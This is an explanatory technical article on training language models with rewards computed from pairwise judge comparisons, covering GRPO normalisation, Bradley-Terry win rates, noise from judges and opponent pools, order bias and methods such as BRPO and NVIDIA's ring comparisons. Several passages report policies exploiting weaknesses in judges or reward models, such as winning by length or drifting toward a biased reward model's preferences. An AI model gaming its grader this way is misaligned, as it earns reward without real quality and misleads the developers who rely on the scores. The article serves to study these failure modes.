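# Training rewards from pairwise matchups: noise, intransitive preferences and exploitable judges

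## How a comparison between two answers becomes a training reward

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the training program changes the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. When a task has a checkable result, as in mathematics or programming, a short script can supply the reward. No script can grade a short story or a travel plan, so for such tasks many developers now have a second model compare two answers and pick the better one, and they compute the reward from the wins and losses.

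When rewards come from pairwise comparisons, an answer's reward depends on which answers it was compared with and how those comparisons turned out, as well as on its quality. The mathematics that chess federations use to rate players applies almost unchanged.

The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over its possible answers to a prompt. A *group* is the set of answers that the policy produces for one prompt in one training step, often eight or sixteen. The *judge* is the model (or, more rarely, the person) that picks the better of two answers. A *matchup reward* is any reward computed from an answer's results in comparisons with other answers.

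### From a reward to a change in the model

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy answers prompt x with y. The policy gradient, the basic update rule of this family of methods, moves the model's parameters in the direction

average over sampled answers y of A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which changing the parameters makes y more likely. The first factor, A(y), is the *advantage* of the answer. A positive advantage raises the probability of y, more so when it is large, and a negative one lowers it.

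Most work on matchup rewards gets its advantages from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Older methods trained a separate network, the critic, to predict how much reward the policy could expect. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group as its own yardstick. If answer i has reward r_i, then

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

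A positive advantage therefore means only that an answer scored above its group's average, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, explains. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical. The full gradient in *DeepSeekMath* also contains a term that keeps the policy close to a frozen earlier model.

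GRPO uses only the order and relative spacing of rewards for answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every reward in a group, or doubling every reward, leaves the advantages unchanged. A set of comparisons can supply that order and spacing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Rewards for those questions hardly vary, so the denominator is small and the advantages are large. The argument over scores and comparisons centres on this division.

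### Four answers and their win matrix

Suppose a policy has written four answers, A, B, C and D, to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, is the simplest model of how they compare. It gives each answer a single strength, and an answer of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a+b). If the strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1, A beats B with probability 8/12, or 0.667, and D with probability 8/9, or 0.889. The table of these probabilities for every pair is the *win matrix*, and the average of an answer's row is its *win rate* against the other three.

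| | against A | against B | against C | against D | win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strength 8) | – | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.785 |
| B (strength 4) | 0.333 | – | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| C (strength 2) | 0.200 | 0.333 | – | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| D (strength 1) | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.333 | – | 0.215 |

Only the ratios of strengths matter. Four answers with strengths 800, 400, 200 and 100 would have the same win matrix.

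Chess's Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold ratio of strengths is 400 points. Doubling the strength adds about 120 points, so if D has a rating of 1000, C has about 1120, B about 1241 and A about 1361. A player with a 120-point lead is expected to win two games in three, whatever the two players' ratings.

The win rates can now serve as rewards. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.214, which gives advantages of about +1.33 for A, +0.47 for B, −0.47 for C and −1.33 for D. Suppose a toy policy gives each of the four answers a probability of 25 percent and has one adjustable number (a logit) for each. One policy-gradient step of size one changes the probabilities to roughly 34, 27, 22 and 17 percent. Real models take far smaller steps and have billions of parameters that all answers share, but the probabilities move in the same direction.

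The toy example uses the win matrix directly, but in real training the matrix is unknown. A real training program has only a handful of verdicts per answer, each a single random draw from the probabilities in the table.

### Why developers moved from scores to comparisons

Developers used comparisons to train reward models long before anyone used them directly as rewards. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of creative writing, describes the usual method: the reward model reads each text alone and gives it a score, and training pushes the preferred text's score above the other's. These scores are the logarithms of Bradley-Terry strengths. The model is fitted by maximum likelihood, the most common algorithm in the field according to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise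 or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). After the fit, the model scores each new answer without comparing it to another. A more recent shortcut is to skip the fit and have a capable language model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Both methods are *pointwise*, meaning they score one answer at a time.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that pointwise scoring stops distinguishing between answers once the policy gets good, based on agents that plan trips and write research reports. As training goes on, the policy's answers become more alike, and their scores crowd into a band such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. When the judge scored the same answers repeatedly, the scores for a single answer varied about as much as the scores between answers. GRPO then divides by the group's small spread, so noise that was harmless in the scores becomes the main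 influence on the gradient. The paper illustrates this variation with a single prompt, which shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

Some months earlier, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had described a closely related problem in image generation, which it calls "illusory advantage". If we ignore the clipping and penalty terms, the size of the GRPO gradient contains a factor of one over the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a trivial gap between tightly packed scores produces a full-sized update. If the reward model is slightly biased, these updates consistently push the policy towards that bias. In training with one reward model, scores rose steadily while the images became unnaturally dark, and with another the colours became oversaturated. Pref-GRPO instead compares every pair of images in the group and uses each image's share of wins as its reward.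 This raised the overall result by 5.84 percent on a benchmark that the same team built.

GRPO's normalisation inflates small gaps between scores, as Wang and colleagues argue, but it also cancels the wider spread of win rates that they count as a benefit. Suppose four answers have scores of 0.87, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give the same advantages because the normalisation removes the scale, so a gap of 0.01 counts for as much as a gap of 0.2. Now suppose the four answers play each other once, and they win three, two, one and no matches. Their win rates are 1, 0.667, 0.333 and 0, which again give the same advantages. Four almost identical answers will still produce a winner and a loser, and GRPO will train on that result as strongly as if the answers differed widely in quality.

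The remaining claim for pairwise judging, which may be enough, is that a judge orders similar answers correctly more often when it sees them together than when it scores them separately. Small variations in a score then do no harm unless they change which answer wins. The claim is plausible, since people also find it easier to pick the better of two essays than to decide whether one deserves 84 or 85. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, reports that a pairwise judge made training more stable. It suggests that such a judge produces fewer outlying scores and therefore conflicts less with the right-or-wrong rewards from checkable tasks in the same run.

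Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful direct test in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on research questions, with eight answers per prompt and the same 72-billion-parameter judge, and varied only how they converted the judge's assessments into rewards. The untrained policy scored 32.13 on a benchmark of research reports. After one pass through the data, the policy scored 46.25 when trained on comparisons of all pairs of answers and 42.79 with the best pointwise method. After the second pass, the all-pairs policy rose to 50.57, while the policy trained on one overall score per answer fell back to 32.14, almost exactly its starting score.

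A different pointwise method, GDPO, which uses separate scores for separate rubric items, reached 50.71. The 0.14-point gap between this and the comparison-based result is negligible, so on this evidence careful use of scores can catch up with comparisons, though more slowly. The judge model used in training also graded the benchmark, so part of every gain may come from learning that judge's preferences.

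A pairwise judge is not always more accurate than a scoring model. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a project on training for creative writing, built a pairwise judge that agreed with the preferred answer less often than the developers' scoring model did. The developers attribute this to the pairwise judge having had far less training data. That explanation is reasonable, but the result still means that the advantage of comparison should be checked for each judge.

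### What comparisons cost

Scoring sixteen answers one at a time takes sixteen calls to the judge. A *round robin*, which compares every answer with every other, takes 120. N answers form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of calls. Language models also tend to favour the answer in one position, either first or second. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders, which doubles the 120 calls to 240.

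Fewer comparisons are needed if one answer serves as a *shared reference* and all the others are compared with it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares this method with the round robin. When each pair is judged in both orders, a shared reference needs 2(N−1) comparisons in total, or 30 for a group of sixteen, while a round robin uses that many to score each answer. Judges that reason at length before deciding need more compute, as *GenSelect* (2025) notes about choosing the best of many candidate solutions. In training, the comparisons are repeated for every prompt at every step.

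Pairwise comparison also loses the absolute scale. A group of four excellent answers and a group of four poor ones can have identical win matrices, and so receive identical rewards. This doesn't affect the update, because GRPO discards the group's overall level anyway, but it does make the training run harder to monitor. A rise in the average score from 0.6 to 0.8 may indicate progress (or a fooled judge), while the average win rate within a group cannot rise.

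The average win rate among answers from the same policy is one half. When two answers are drawn independently from that policy, only their labels distinguish the first from the second, so each wins half the time on average, counting a tie as half a win. The average is also exactly one half within every round robin, whatever the judge decides, because each of the N(N−1)/2 matches is worth one point and each of the N answers plays N−1 matches. In the running example, the win rates 0.785, 0.600, 0.400 and 0.215 add up to 2, so their average is 0.5.

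A win rate can show a policy's progress only if the opponent is a different policy. After the single training step in the toy example, the new policy beats the old one in about 54 percent of matches, counting a match between two identical answers as half a win. Its win rate against itself is still 50 percent, and would be the same after a thousand such steps, or if the policy had got worse. Yang and colleagues therefore use the reward curve from their tournaments only to check that the computation is running normally, and they judge the policy by separate tests.

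The identity holds only when the opponents come from the same policy and the reward counts wins. A win rate against a fixed answer from another model can change, and so can an average of the scores the judge gives during the comparison. Some developers have chosen one of these rewards.

### Who trains this way

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls comparing answers in pairs "the de facto standard" in training on feedback from AI judges. It names Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as leading models that rely on the method. The details differ a good deal between developers, and even between NVIDIA models.

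*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that reads two answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both, and gives each a helpfulness mark from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6 to show which answer is better and by how much. An answer's reward is the average of its marks from two matches, which avoids comparing every answer with every other, and the ranking is used only to break ties. This is a matchup reward because the marks come from comparisons, but it does not count wins, so two good answers compared with each other can both get high marks. The reward is also adjusted for length, because the model's private reasoning had begun to grow quickly during this training even though the judge was given only the final answers.

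*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adds up marks in the same way but uses more compute to compare all pairs, to get a better signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares each of the policy's answers with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open model from Google, and no longer with the policy's other answers.

Outside NVIDIA, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) also compares each answer with a reference answer prepared in advance, and gives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 if the answer is worse, similar or better. *Seed1.5-Thinking* asks a judge whether one response is better than the other, and uses the probability the judge assigns to its "yes" or "no" as the reward. This reward estimates the entry in the win matrix itself, while other methods record only a win or a loss.

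The approach can produce answers that people like better. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combined pairwise rewards with a curriculum for creative writing, without human preference data or a stronger model as teacher. Human readers preferred the trained model's writing to the base model's 70.5 percent of the time. This is stronger evidence than a gain measured by an AI judge, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the comparisons and how much from the curriculum.

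### Luck, opponents and taste

A matchup reward can mislead in three separate ways, and the four answers illustrate all of them.

The first source of error is chance. D is the weakest answer in the group but still beats A in one match out of nine. If a training step plays this match only once and D happens to win, it will reward D at A's expense. Liu and colleagues call these fluctuations random errors. They shrink as matches are repeated, so the practical question is how many matches a developer has to run before the rewards reflect the win matrix more than chance.

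A win rate also depends on the choice of opponents. B's win rate is 0.600 against the other three answers, 0.733 if it meets only C and D, and 0.333 if it meets only A. None of these differences is due to luck. A developer who changes the *opponent pool*, the distribution from which opponents are drawn, changes what the win rate measures. If the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger answer still has a higher win rate than a weaker one when both face the same opponents. But a judge's preferences may not follow this model. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no list of strengths can describe the results, and which answer ranks highest depends on the opponents.

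The third is the judge's preferences, which the win matrix records and which may differ from what is good. Suppose B is the best answer but A beats it by being longer. Running more matches or choosing the pairings more fairly will not help, because more precise win rates would only push the policy towards A more reliably. Liu and colleagues give a consistent preference for length as their example of a systematic error, the kind that repeated comparisons do not remove.

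*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that as policies became larger and more capable, they tended to exploit weaknesses in the reward model more, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Judges that reason before they decide helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new pairwise judge from the Ultra model itself.

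## How much luck there is in meeting one opponent

The matchup reward that takes the least compute uses a single match per answer. The training program draws one opponent for each answer from the rest of the group, calls the judge once, and gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With the four answers of the running example, whose strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1, this reward is often misleading. A, the best of the four, loses its match 21.5 percent of the time, and D, the worst, wins its match equally often. If A and B each play one match against separately drawn opponents, A gets the higher reward in 31 percent of cases and B in 13 percent. In the other 56 percent, their rewards are equal and don't show which answer is better.

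### The judge's randomness and the luck of the draw

B's reward depends on which opponent it meets and on how the judge happens to rule. Write p for B's chance of beating the opponent it has drawn. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits the variance of the reward into two parts:

variance of the reward = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term measures how unpredictable the verdict remains once the opponent is known. The second measures how much B's chance of winning changes from one opponent to another.

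B meets A, C or D with equal probability, and its chances of beating them are 0.333, 0.667 and 0.800. The variance from the judge's randomness is p(1 − p), which is 0.222, 0.222 and 0.160 for the three opponents, or 0.2015 on average. The choice of opponent adds 0.0385, the variance of B's chances around their mean of 0.6. The total is 0.240, so the judge's randomness accounts for about 84 percent of B's luck and the choice of opponent for the rest. For A, the choice of opponent hardly matters (0.008 out of 0.169), because A is the favourite against everyone.

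Even a perfect judge would remove little of the luck in B's result. If the judge always picks the stronger answer, B loses to A and beats C and D, so its win rate is two thirds and the variance of a single match is 0.222, barely less than before. All of that variance now comes from which opponent B draws. A always wins and D always loses, so a perfect judge removes the luck for the strongest and weakest answers but leaves most of it for the two in between.

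Repeating a match reduces only the luck that comes from the judge. If B plays the same opponent a hundred times, the variance from the judge falls to 0.002, but the variance from the draw of the opponent stays at 0.0385. Reducing that part requires varying the opponents, and a round robin removes it completely because every answer meets all the others.

### How many matches it takes to tell A from B

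The win rates of A and B differ by 0.185. The variances of their one-match rewards are 0.169 and 0.240, which add up to 0.409. After n independent matches each, the standard deviation of the difference between their average rewards is the square root of 0.409/n. For the true gap to be twice that standard deviation, at which point chance would put B ahead only about 2 percent of the time, n has to be

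4 × 0.409 / 0.185² ≈ 48

That makes 192 matches if all four answers play 48 each. A round robin needs fewer because each match counts for both answers and no answer gets weaker opponents by luck. Twenty round robins, or 120 matches, separate A and B equally well, though that is still a lot of matches for four answers to one prompt.

Fortunately, training doesn't have to settle every pair in every group. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves that the average result of a sampled answer against the other samples has the right expected value, namely its win rate against the current policy. This holds even if there is only one opponent. A lucky win by D on one prompt therefore tends to cancel against an unlucky loss by a similar answer on another. (The proof covers rewards before GRPO divides them by each group's own spread, so it applies only approximately to GRPO.)

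Errors in comparisons can ruin a training run even when they cancel out on average. Yu trained small networks to land a simulated spacecraft, using only comparisons between attempts in groups of eight. With correct comparisons, the average final score was 262. When Yu reversed a quarter of the comparison results at random, the expected update kept its direction but shrank by half, and the average score fell to 70, with large differences between runs. Errors at about the same rate, but mainly on near-ties, barely lowered the score, to 258.

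The second kind of error is closer to the Bradley-Terry model, in which D rarely beats A but often beats C. A judge's overall error rate therefore predicts the damage poorly, and a developer would do better to check how often the judge gets easy pairs wrong. Yu also found that subtracting a learned prediction of the result, based on the situation alone, brought the score under random reversals back to 259. These are control tasks with small networks, though, so language models may tolerate more or less noise.

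### Giving everyone the same opponent

A shared reference deals with the luck of the draw differently. Suppose B draws A as its opponent and C draws D. B's chance of winning is 0.333 and C's is 0.667, so C is more likely to win even though it is the weaker answer. If B draws D and C draws A instead, their chances are 0.800 and 0.200, which exaggerates the difference between them.

Now suppose B and C play the same opponent. Against A, B has a 0.333 chance of winning and C has a 0.200 chance. Against D, their chances are 0.800 and 0.667. Replacing A with D raises both chances by 0.467, so the gap between them stays at 0.133. GRPO subtracts the group average, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the update. The two increases aren't always equal, but in the Bradley-Terry model, changing the shared opponent never reverses the order of B and C.

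Giving B and C the same opponent removes only some of the noise in comparing them. If the opponents come only from A and D, the difference between B's and C's one-match rewards has a variance of 0.491 when each opponent is drawn independently and 0.382 when B and C share one. The remaining variance comes from the judge's randomness, which a shared opponent doesn't reduce.

A shared reference also limits how much information a clear verdict provides. With a perfect judge, B and C both lose to A and both beat D, so using either A or D as the reference doesn't separate B from C. One reference only divides the group into answers that beat it and answers that don't. If the reference is very good or very bad, nearly all the answers fall on the same side.

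### BRPO, step by step

The *Writing-Zero* team built its training method, BRPO (Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization), around such a reference. For each prompt it works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of answers, 16 in the team's example, and the program picks one of them at random as the reference.
2. The judge compares each answer with the reference. It writes down criteria that suit the prompt and the pair, discusses both answers, and gives each a score between 0 and 10.
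3. An answer receives +1 if its score is higher than the reference's, and −1 otherwise. If the judge votes several times, the answer has to win every vote to get +1.
4. This number is the advantage. BRPO doesn't subtract the group's mean or divide by its standard deviation.
5. The program adds up the group's rewards and divides by the size of the group. If the result is above 0.6 or below −0.6, it discards the prompt for that step.

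The team had considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy soon produced better answers. A reference from the current group improves along with the policy.

The team left out the normalisation because, they say, the advantages have an expected value of zero anyway. This is true on average over many choices of reference, since if two answers come from the same policy and chance decides which is the reference, the other should win as often as it loses. But the advantages in a single group may not add up to zero. In a group where five answers beat the reference, BRPO gives five rewards of +1 and eleven of −1, which add up to −6. GRPO would give the winners +1.48 and the others −0.67, which cancel out.

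The average isn't quite zero either. The reference is also one of the 16 answers, and since it can't score higher than itself, it receives −1. Without any ties, this lowers the expected advantage to −1/16, or about −0.06. Ties also count as −1. If a fraction t of the other comparisons end in a tie, the expected advantage across the group is

−(1 + 15t) / 16

The size of t depends on the judge. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later project by several of the same developers, shows its judge each pair in both orders and labels the pair "Same" if the two verdicts contradict each other. This happened in about 30 percent of pairs at the start of training and 45 percent by step 70. With the original +1 and −1 rule, those rates would give expected advantages of −0.34 and −0.48.

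A deduction that is the same for every answer lowers the probability of whatever the policy writes, but because the probabilities must add up to one, these reductions cancel over many samples. The deduction still adds noise, which subtracting the mean would have removed without any drawback.

Counting a tie as a defeat does more lasting damage, because some answers tie more often than others. Suppose one answer wins half its comparisons and loses the other half, so its average reward is 0. Another wins 40 percent, ties 40 percent and loses 20 percent. It wins twice as often as it loses, but its average reward is −0.2. BRPO would favour the first answer, and more data would not correct this.

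*Writing-Zero* left open whether inconsistent verdicts should get 0 or −1. In the later project, Jia and colleagues kept the random reference but replaced the two-valued reward with a graded one. The judge scores the pair from −2 to 2 on each of several criteria, where 0 is a tie, and the program takes a weighted average.

### What the filter throws away

The filter is meant for outlier references, which are unusually good or bad or have some superficial feature that the judge overreacts to. With such a reference, almost all the rewards are identical, so they provide little information about the other answers.

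Consider 16 answers in a strict order of quality and a judge that never makes a mistake. If the reference is the r-th best, r − 1 answers beat it and the other 17 − r, including the reference itself, get −1. The rewards add up to 2r − 18. The program discards the group if this total is more than 9.6 away from zero, which happens when the reference is one of the best four or the worst three. So 7 of the 16 possible references trigger the filter, and 44 percent of the groups go to waste after the policy has written all the answers and the judge has compared them. (The two ends differ because of the comparison of the reference with itself.)

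If the judge tossed a coin for every comparison, the filter would discard only about 2 percent of groups, because fifteen tosses rarely come out lopsided enough to trigger it. The filter removes uninformative references but can't detect an unreliable judge, so a low discard rate isn't evidence of good judging.

It also changes which answers BRPO can distinguish. With the perfect judge, the surviving references are those ranked fifth to thirteenth. The best four answers beat all of them, so in every group that reaches the update, the best answer and the fourth best receive the same +1. The policy can still learn to prefer the better kind of answer, because answers of that kind will be in the top four in more groups. But the signal is weakest among the best answers, where it matters most for improving a good policy.

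### Sixteen answers in a ring

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranges the 16 answers to each prompt in a ring and compares each answer with the next one, and the last with the first. The answers therefore have no common opponent, and their opponents are not drawn independently. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt, while a round robin takes 120. With 128 prompts in a training step, that is 2,048 comparisons instead of 15,360.

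Each answer plays one match against each of two opponents, and is shown to the judge first in one match and second in the other. This gives a less noisy average than two matches against the same opponent. In the four-answer example, the variance of B's average is 0.110 with two different opponents and 0.139 with two matches against one randomly drawn opponent.

If the program counted only wins, however, a ring would still be a very rough measure. Take the perfect judge and the strict order again. The best answer wins both its matches. The eighth best also wins both if its neighbours come from the eight answers below it, and the probability of that is

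8/15 × 7/14 ≈ 0.27

In more than a quarter of groups, a mid-ranked answer would receive the same reward as the best one. In a randomly ordered ring, each answer has a one in three chance of being better than both its neighbours, so on average more than five of the 16 would tie for first place.

Graded marks reduce the effect of this luck, because the reward averages the judge's marks instead of counting wins. The eighth-best answer might beat two weak ones and still get only 3 out of 5, while the best gets 5. When two marks tie, the program subtracts the judge's ranking of the pair (from 1 to 6) from 3.5, then adds the result to the first answer's mark and subtracts it from the second's. A ranking of 3, the narrowest preference for the first answer, turns two marks of 4 into 4.5 and 3.5, the same gap as if the judge had marked them one point apart.

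The marks protect an answer from the luck of which opponent it draws only to the extent that they reflect its own quality and ignore its opponent. A judge that managed this perfectly could have scored each answer alone. The ring therefore relies on the judge's ability to score consistently, which developers hoped not to need when they turned to comparisons. Seeing a second answer may still make the marks more accurate, but the fewer opponents an answer meets, the more its result depends on the marks.

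For a later model, as already mentioned, NVIDIA went back to comparing all pairs.

### Does comparing all pairs give better policies?

*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a paper from Meta, reports the most direct published comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on everyday user requests and used the same model as the judge. Each group had eight answers. In one run, the program picked one answer at random as the reference and compared the other seven with it, in both orders. In another, it compared all pairs in both orders. The judge gave scores from 0 to 10 in each comparison, and an answer's reward was its average score.

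The table shows the trained policies' results on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, two benchmarks in which a stronger model compares a policy's answers with a fixed opponent's. The results in the third column are corrected for answer length.

| reward | judgments per prompt | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
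| none (before training) | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| each answer scored alone | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| one shared reference | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| all pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

Comparing all pairs did best in every column. The difference is clearest on the hard prompts, where training with a single reference brought no improvement and the uncertainty intervals for the two methods (5.5 to 7.1 and 7.7 to 9.3) don't overlap. The intervals do overlap for creative writing, so the small lead there may be chance. Training with a single reference didn't consistently beat scoring each answer alone.

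More comparisons helped, at least with a weak judge. But the all-pairs run used four times as many judgments as the single-reference run, so the experiment can't show which format works better with the same number of judgments. A fairer test would have given the single-reference run four votes per comparison. Scoring answers in groups of three involved further judging, but it improved only the result on hard prompts, which rose to 10.1. The other three results were lower than with all pairs.

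Yu tested versions with more nearly equal comparison budgets in the control tasks. One version paired the attempts at random at every time step, giving each a single opponent, and used about 15 percent of the available comparisons. Another compared all pairs but only at every tenth step, using about 10 percent. On a simulated running task, the single-opponent version kept 81 percent of the performance achieved with all the comparisons, and the all-pairs version kept 99 percent. The two versions performed similarly on the landing task.

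Yu explains that a single comparison makes the advantage a noisy +1 or −1, while little changes within ten time steps, so skipping nine of them loses hardly any information. Language-model training has no close equivalent to skipping those time steps. Making more comparisons per prompt on the same budget means using fewer prompts, and one prompt can't replace another as easily as one time step can replace the next. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 99 percent as a forecast for language models.

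Developers keep looking for shortcuts in judging because it takes so much computation. In the training run that Jia and colleagues describe, the judge was as large as the policy and ran on 128 graphics processors. Judging took 45 percent of the time in every training step, more than writing the answers, even though the judge compared each answer with only one reference.

### Order bias, swapped orders and repeated votes

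The order in which a judge reads two answers also affects its scores. *Writing-Zero* used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write example judgments for training its own judge. The better answer came first in exactly half the cases, but Claude gave the first answer the higher score about 60 percent of the time. *Writing-Zero* therefore showed Claude each of 1,000 pairs in both orders and kept only the 500 for which it picked the better answer both times.

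If the program chooses the order at random, this bias is another source of luck, and the law of total variance gives its size. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first with probability 0.6. An answer's chance of winning is then 0.6 or 0.4, depending on its position. The variance of its reward is 0.25, of which the judge's randomness contributes 0.24 and the order only 0.01.

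Showing the pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts reduces the variance to 0.12. Asking twice in the same randomly chosen order would reduce it to 0.13, provided the verdicts are independent. So with a bias of this size, most of the benefit of swapping comes from having a second verdict. Similarly, Yu proved that order bias leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the order doesn't depend on the answers, and found in an experiment that it lowered the score on the landing task only from 262 to 250.

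The condition matters because, if a program always showed this judge the reference first, an answer as good as the reference would win only 40 percent of the time. GRPO would subtract most of the resulting penalty along with the group average, but BRPO would keep it, giving such an answer an expected advantage of −0.2.

A judge with no order bias on average can still be swayed by order in individual cases. The *Writing-Zero* judge at first tended to favour the second answer, and further training brought its preferences close to an even split. But it might still favour the first answer in some pairs because it comes first, and the second in others because it comes second, which we can detect only by having it judge the same pair in both orders.

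Jia and colleagues measured a contradiction rate of 45 percent, which is high by this test. A judge would produce the same rate if it tossed a coin for nine pairs out of ten, or if position alone decided 45 percent of them. We can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is right. The developers point out that answers from the same policy resemble each other more than the pairs in a benchmark do, and on six test sets the same judge contradicted itself in only 6 to 21 percent of cases. Benchmark accuracy is therefore likely to overstate how reliable a judge will be during training.

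Repeated votes directly reduce the randomness in the judge's verdict, and *Writing-Zero* reports how much they help. On pairs of creative and cultural texts, its judge agreed with the human preference 57.5 percent of the time with one vote and 59.2 percent with a majority of eight. On everyday texts such as messages and social media posts, agreement rose from 54.8 to 57.6 percent.

These gains are small for eight times as many votes. If each vote on the creative texts had been right with a probability of 57.5 percent, independently of the others, a majority of eight would have been right about 66 percent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The judge got only about a fifth of that improvement. Most of its disagreements with people must therefore recur from vote to vote, so voting can't remove them.

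The team tried training with two votes per comparison instead of one. On the team's own writing test, the policy's score rose from 1.23 to 3.84 with one vote and to 3.86 with two. On the public benchmark WritingBench, it scored 8.29 with one vote and 8.35 with two. Two runs of the same method could easily differ by this much. Besides reducing noise, the second vote made the reward stricter, because BRPO gives +1 only for winning both. An answer exactly as good as the reference wins two independent votes a quarter of the time, so its expected advantage drops from 0 to −0.5. Averaging the two votes would have reduced the noise without this penalty.

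## How the choice of opponents changes what is rewarded

An answer's win rate depends on its opponents as well as on the answer itself. If the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, changing the opponents that two answers share never reverses which one has the higher win rate. Otherwise, the choice of opponents can determine which answer training favours.

### An answer that beats both rivals and earns less

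Suppose the prompt asks for a poem. X is in free verse, while Y and Z are sonnets, and Z's rhymes are clumsy. The judge picks X over either sonnet 51 percent of the time, but it nearly always picks Y over Z.

| | against X | against Y | against Z | win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Y | 0.49 | – | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Z | 0.49 | 0.05 | – | 0.27 |

X beats both Y and Z, and there is no cycle, yet Y has a much higher win rate than X. GRPO would turn these win rates into advantages of +0.05 for X, +1.20 for Y and −1.25 for Z, so training would strongly reinforce Y and barely reinforce X.

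Very little of Z is enough to put Y ahead. Let z be Z's share of the opponent pool, and count a match between identical answers as half a win. Y does 0.01 worse than X against every X or Y in the pool, and 0.44 better against every Z. The difference between their win rates is therefore

Y's win rate − X's win rate = 0.44z − 0.01(1 − z) = 0.45z − 0.01

This is positive whenever z is above 1/45, or about 2.2 percent. If Z makes up a tenth of the pool, Y leads by 0.035. More matches would only measure that lead more precisely. If the developer wanted to reward the answer that beats the others, the pool has introduced a bias that more matches would not reduce.

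Y is a good sonnet that loses narrowly to free verse, and many readers would call it the better poem, so X doesn't clearly deserve to win. The problem is that the ranking of X and Y depends on how many bad sonnets are in the pool, which has nothing to do with either poem.

When the opponents come from the policy itself, the pool changes during training. Suppose the policy starts by writing each poem a third of the time, and each poem's share grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to the gap between its win rate and one half. Y's share climbs to about 62 percent while Z almost disappears. Once Z falls below 2.2 percent, X has a higher win rate than Y and slowly takes over, but it matches Y's share only after nearly five times as much training as Y took to peak. With the same judge, a short run therefore produces mostly Y and a long run mostly X.

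### Three meanings of "best"

Voting theorists have long known that the same pairwise results can produce different winners under different rules. The *Borda* winner has the highest average win rate. The *Copeland* winner beats the most opponents, where beating an opponent means winning more than half the comparisons with it. A *Condorcet* winner beats every opponent. There may not be one, but if there is, it is also the Copeland winner. In the example, Y is the Borda winner, and X is both the Copeland and the Condorcet winner. Extra copies of Z can change the Borda winner, but X remains the Condorcet winner unless a new opponent beats it.

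Most matchup rewards are Borda scores, even when the program runs one match per pair and counts wins, which looks like Copeland's method. Each verdict is a random draw, so the expected number of wins is the sum of the winning probabilities, which is 1.44 for Y and 1.02 for X. Scoring against a shared reference also gives a Borda score, with the reference as the only opponent.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge its own answers. Its reward is a Borda score, and so would favour Y, although the paper describes it as Copeland-style. The model writes four answers to each prompt and judges every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is the number of verdicts in its favour, divided by a constant. An answer that wins three of the four verdicts against an opponent therefore gets three points, where Copeland's method would record one victory.

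SERL also trains the judge, which receives +1 if the winner it picks has a higher reward than the loser, and −1 if the winner has a lower one. Y usually has the higher reward, so the judge would usually be penalised for preferring X to Y, even though it prefers X in most of its verdicts on the pair. Training would remove the conflict between the two meanings of "best" by changing the judge's preferences to fit the Borda ranking.

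SERL also limits which opponents count by length. To keep long answers from winning because of their length, the program counts a verdict only if the two answers' lengths differ by less than about 20 percent. But the reward formula still divides by the total number of verdicts, including those that don't count. If three answers have 500 words each and the fourth has 1,000, the fourth has no valid opponents and gets a reward of 0, the same as if it had lost every match.

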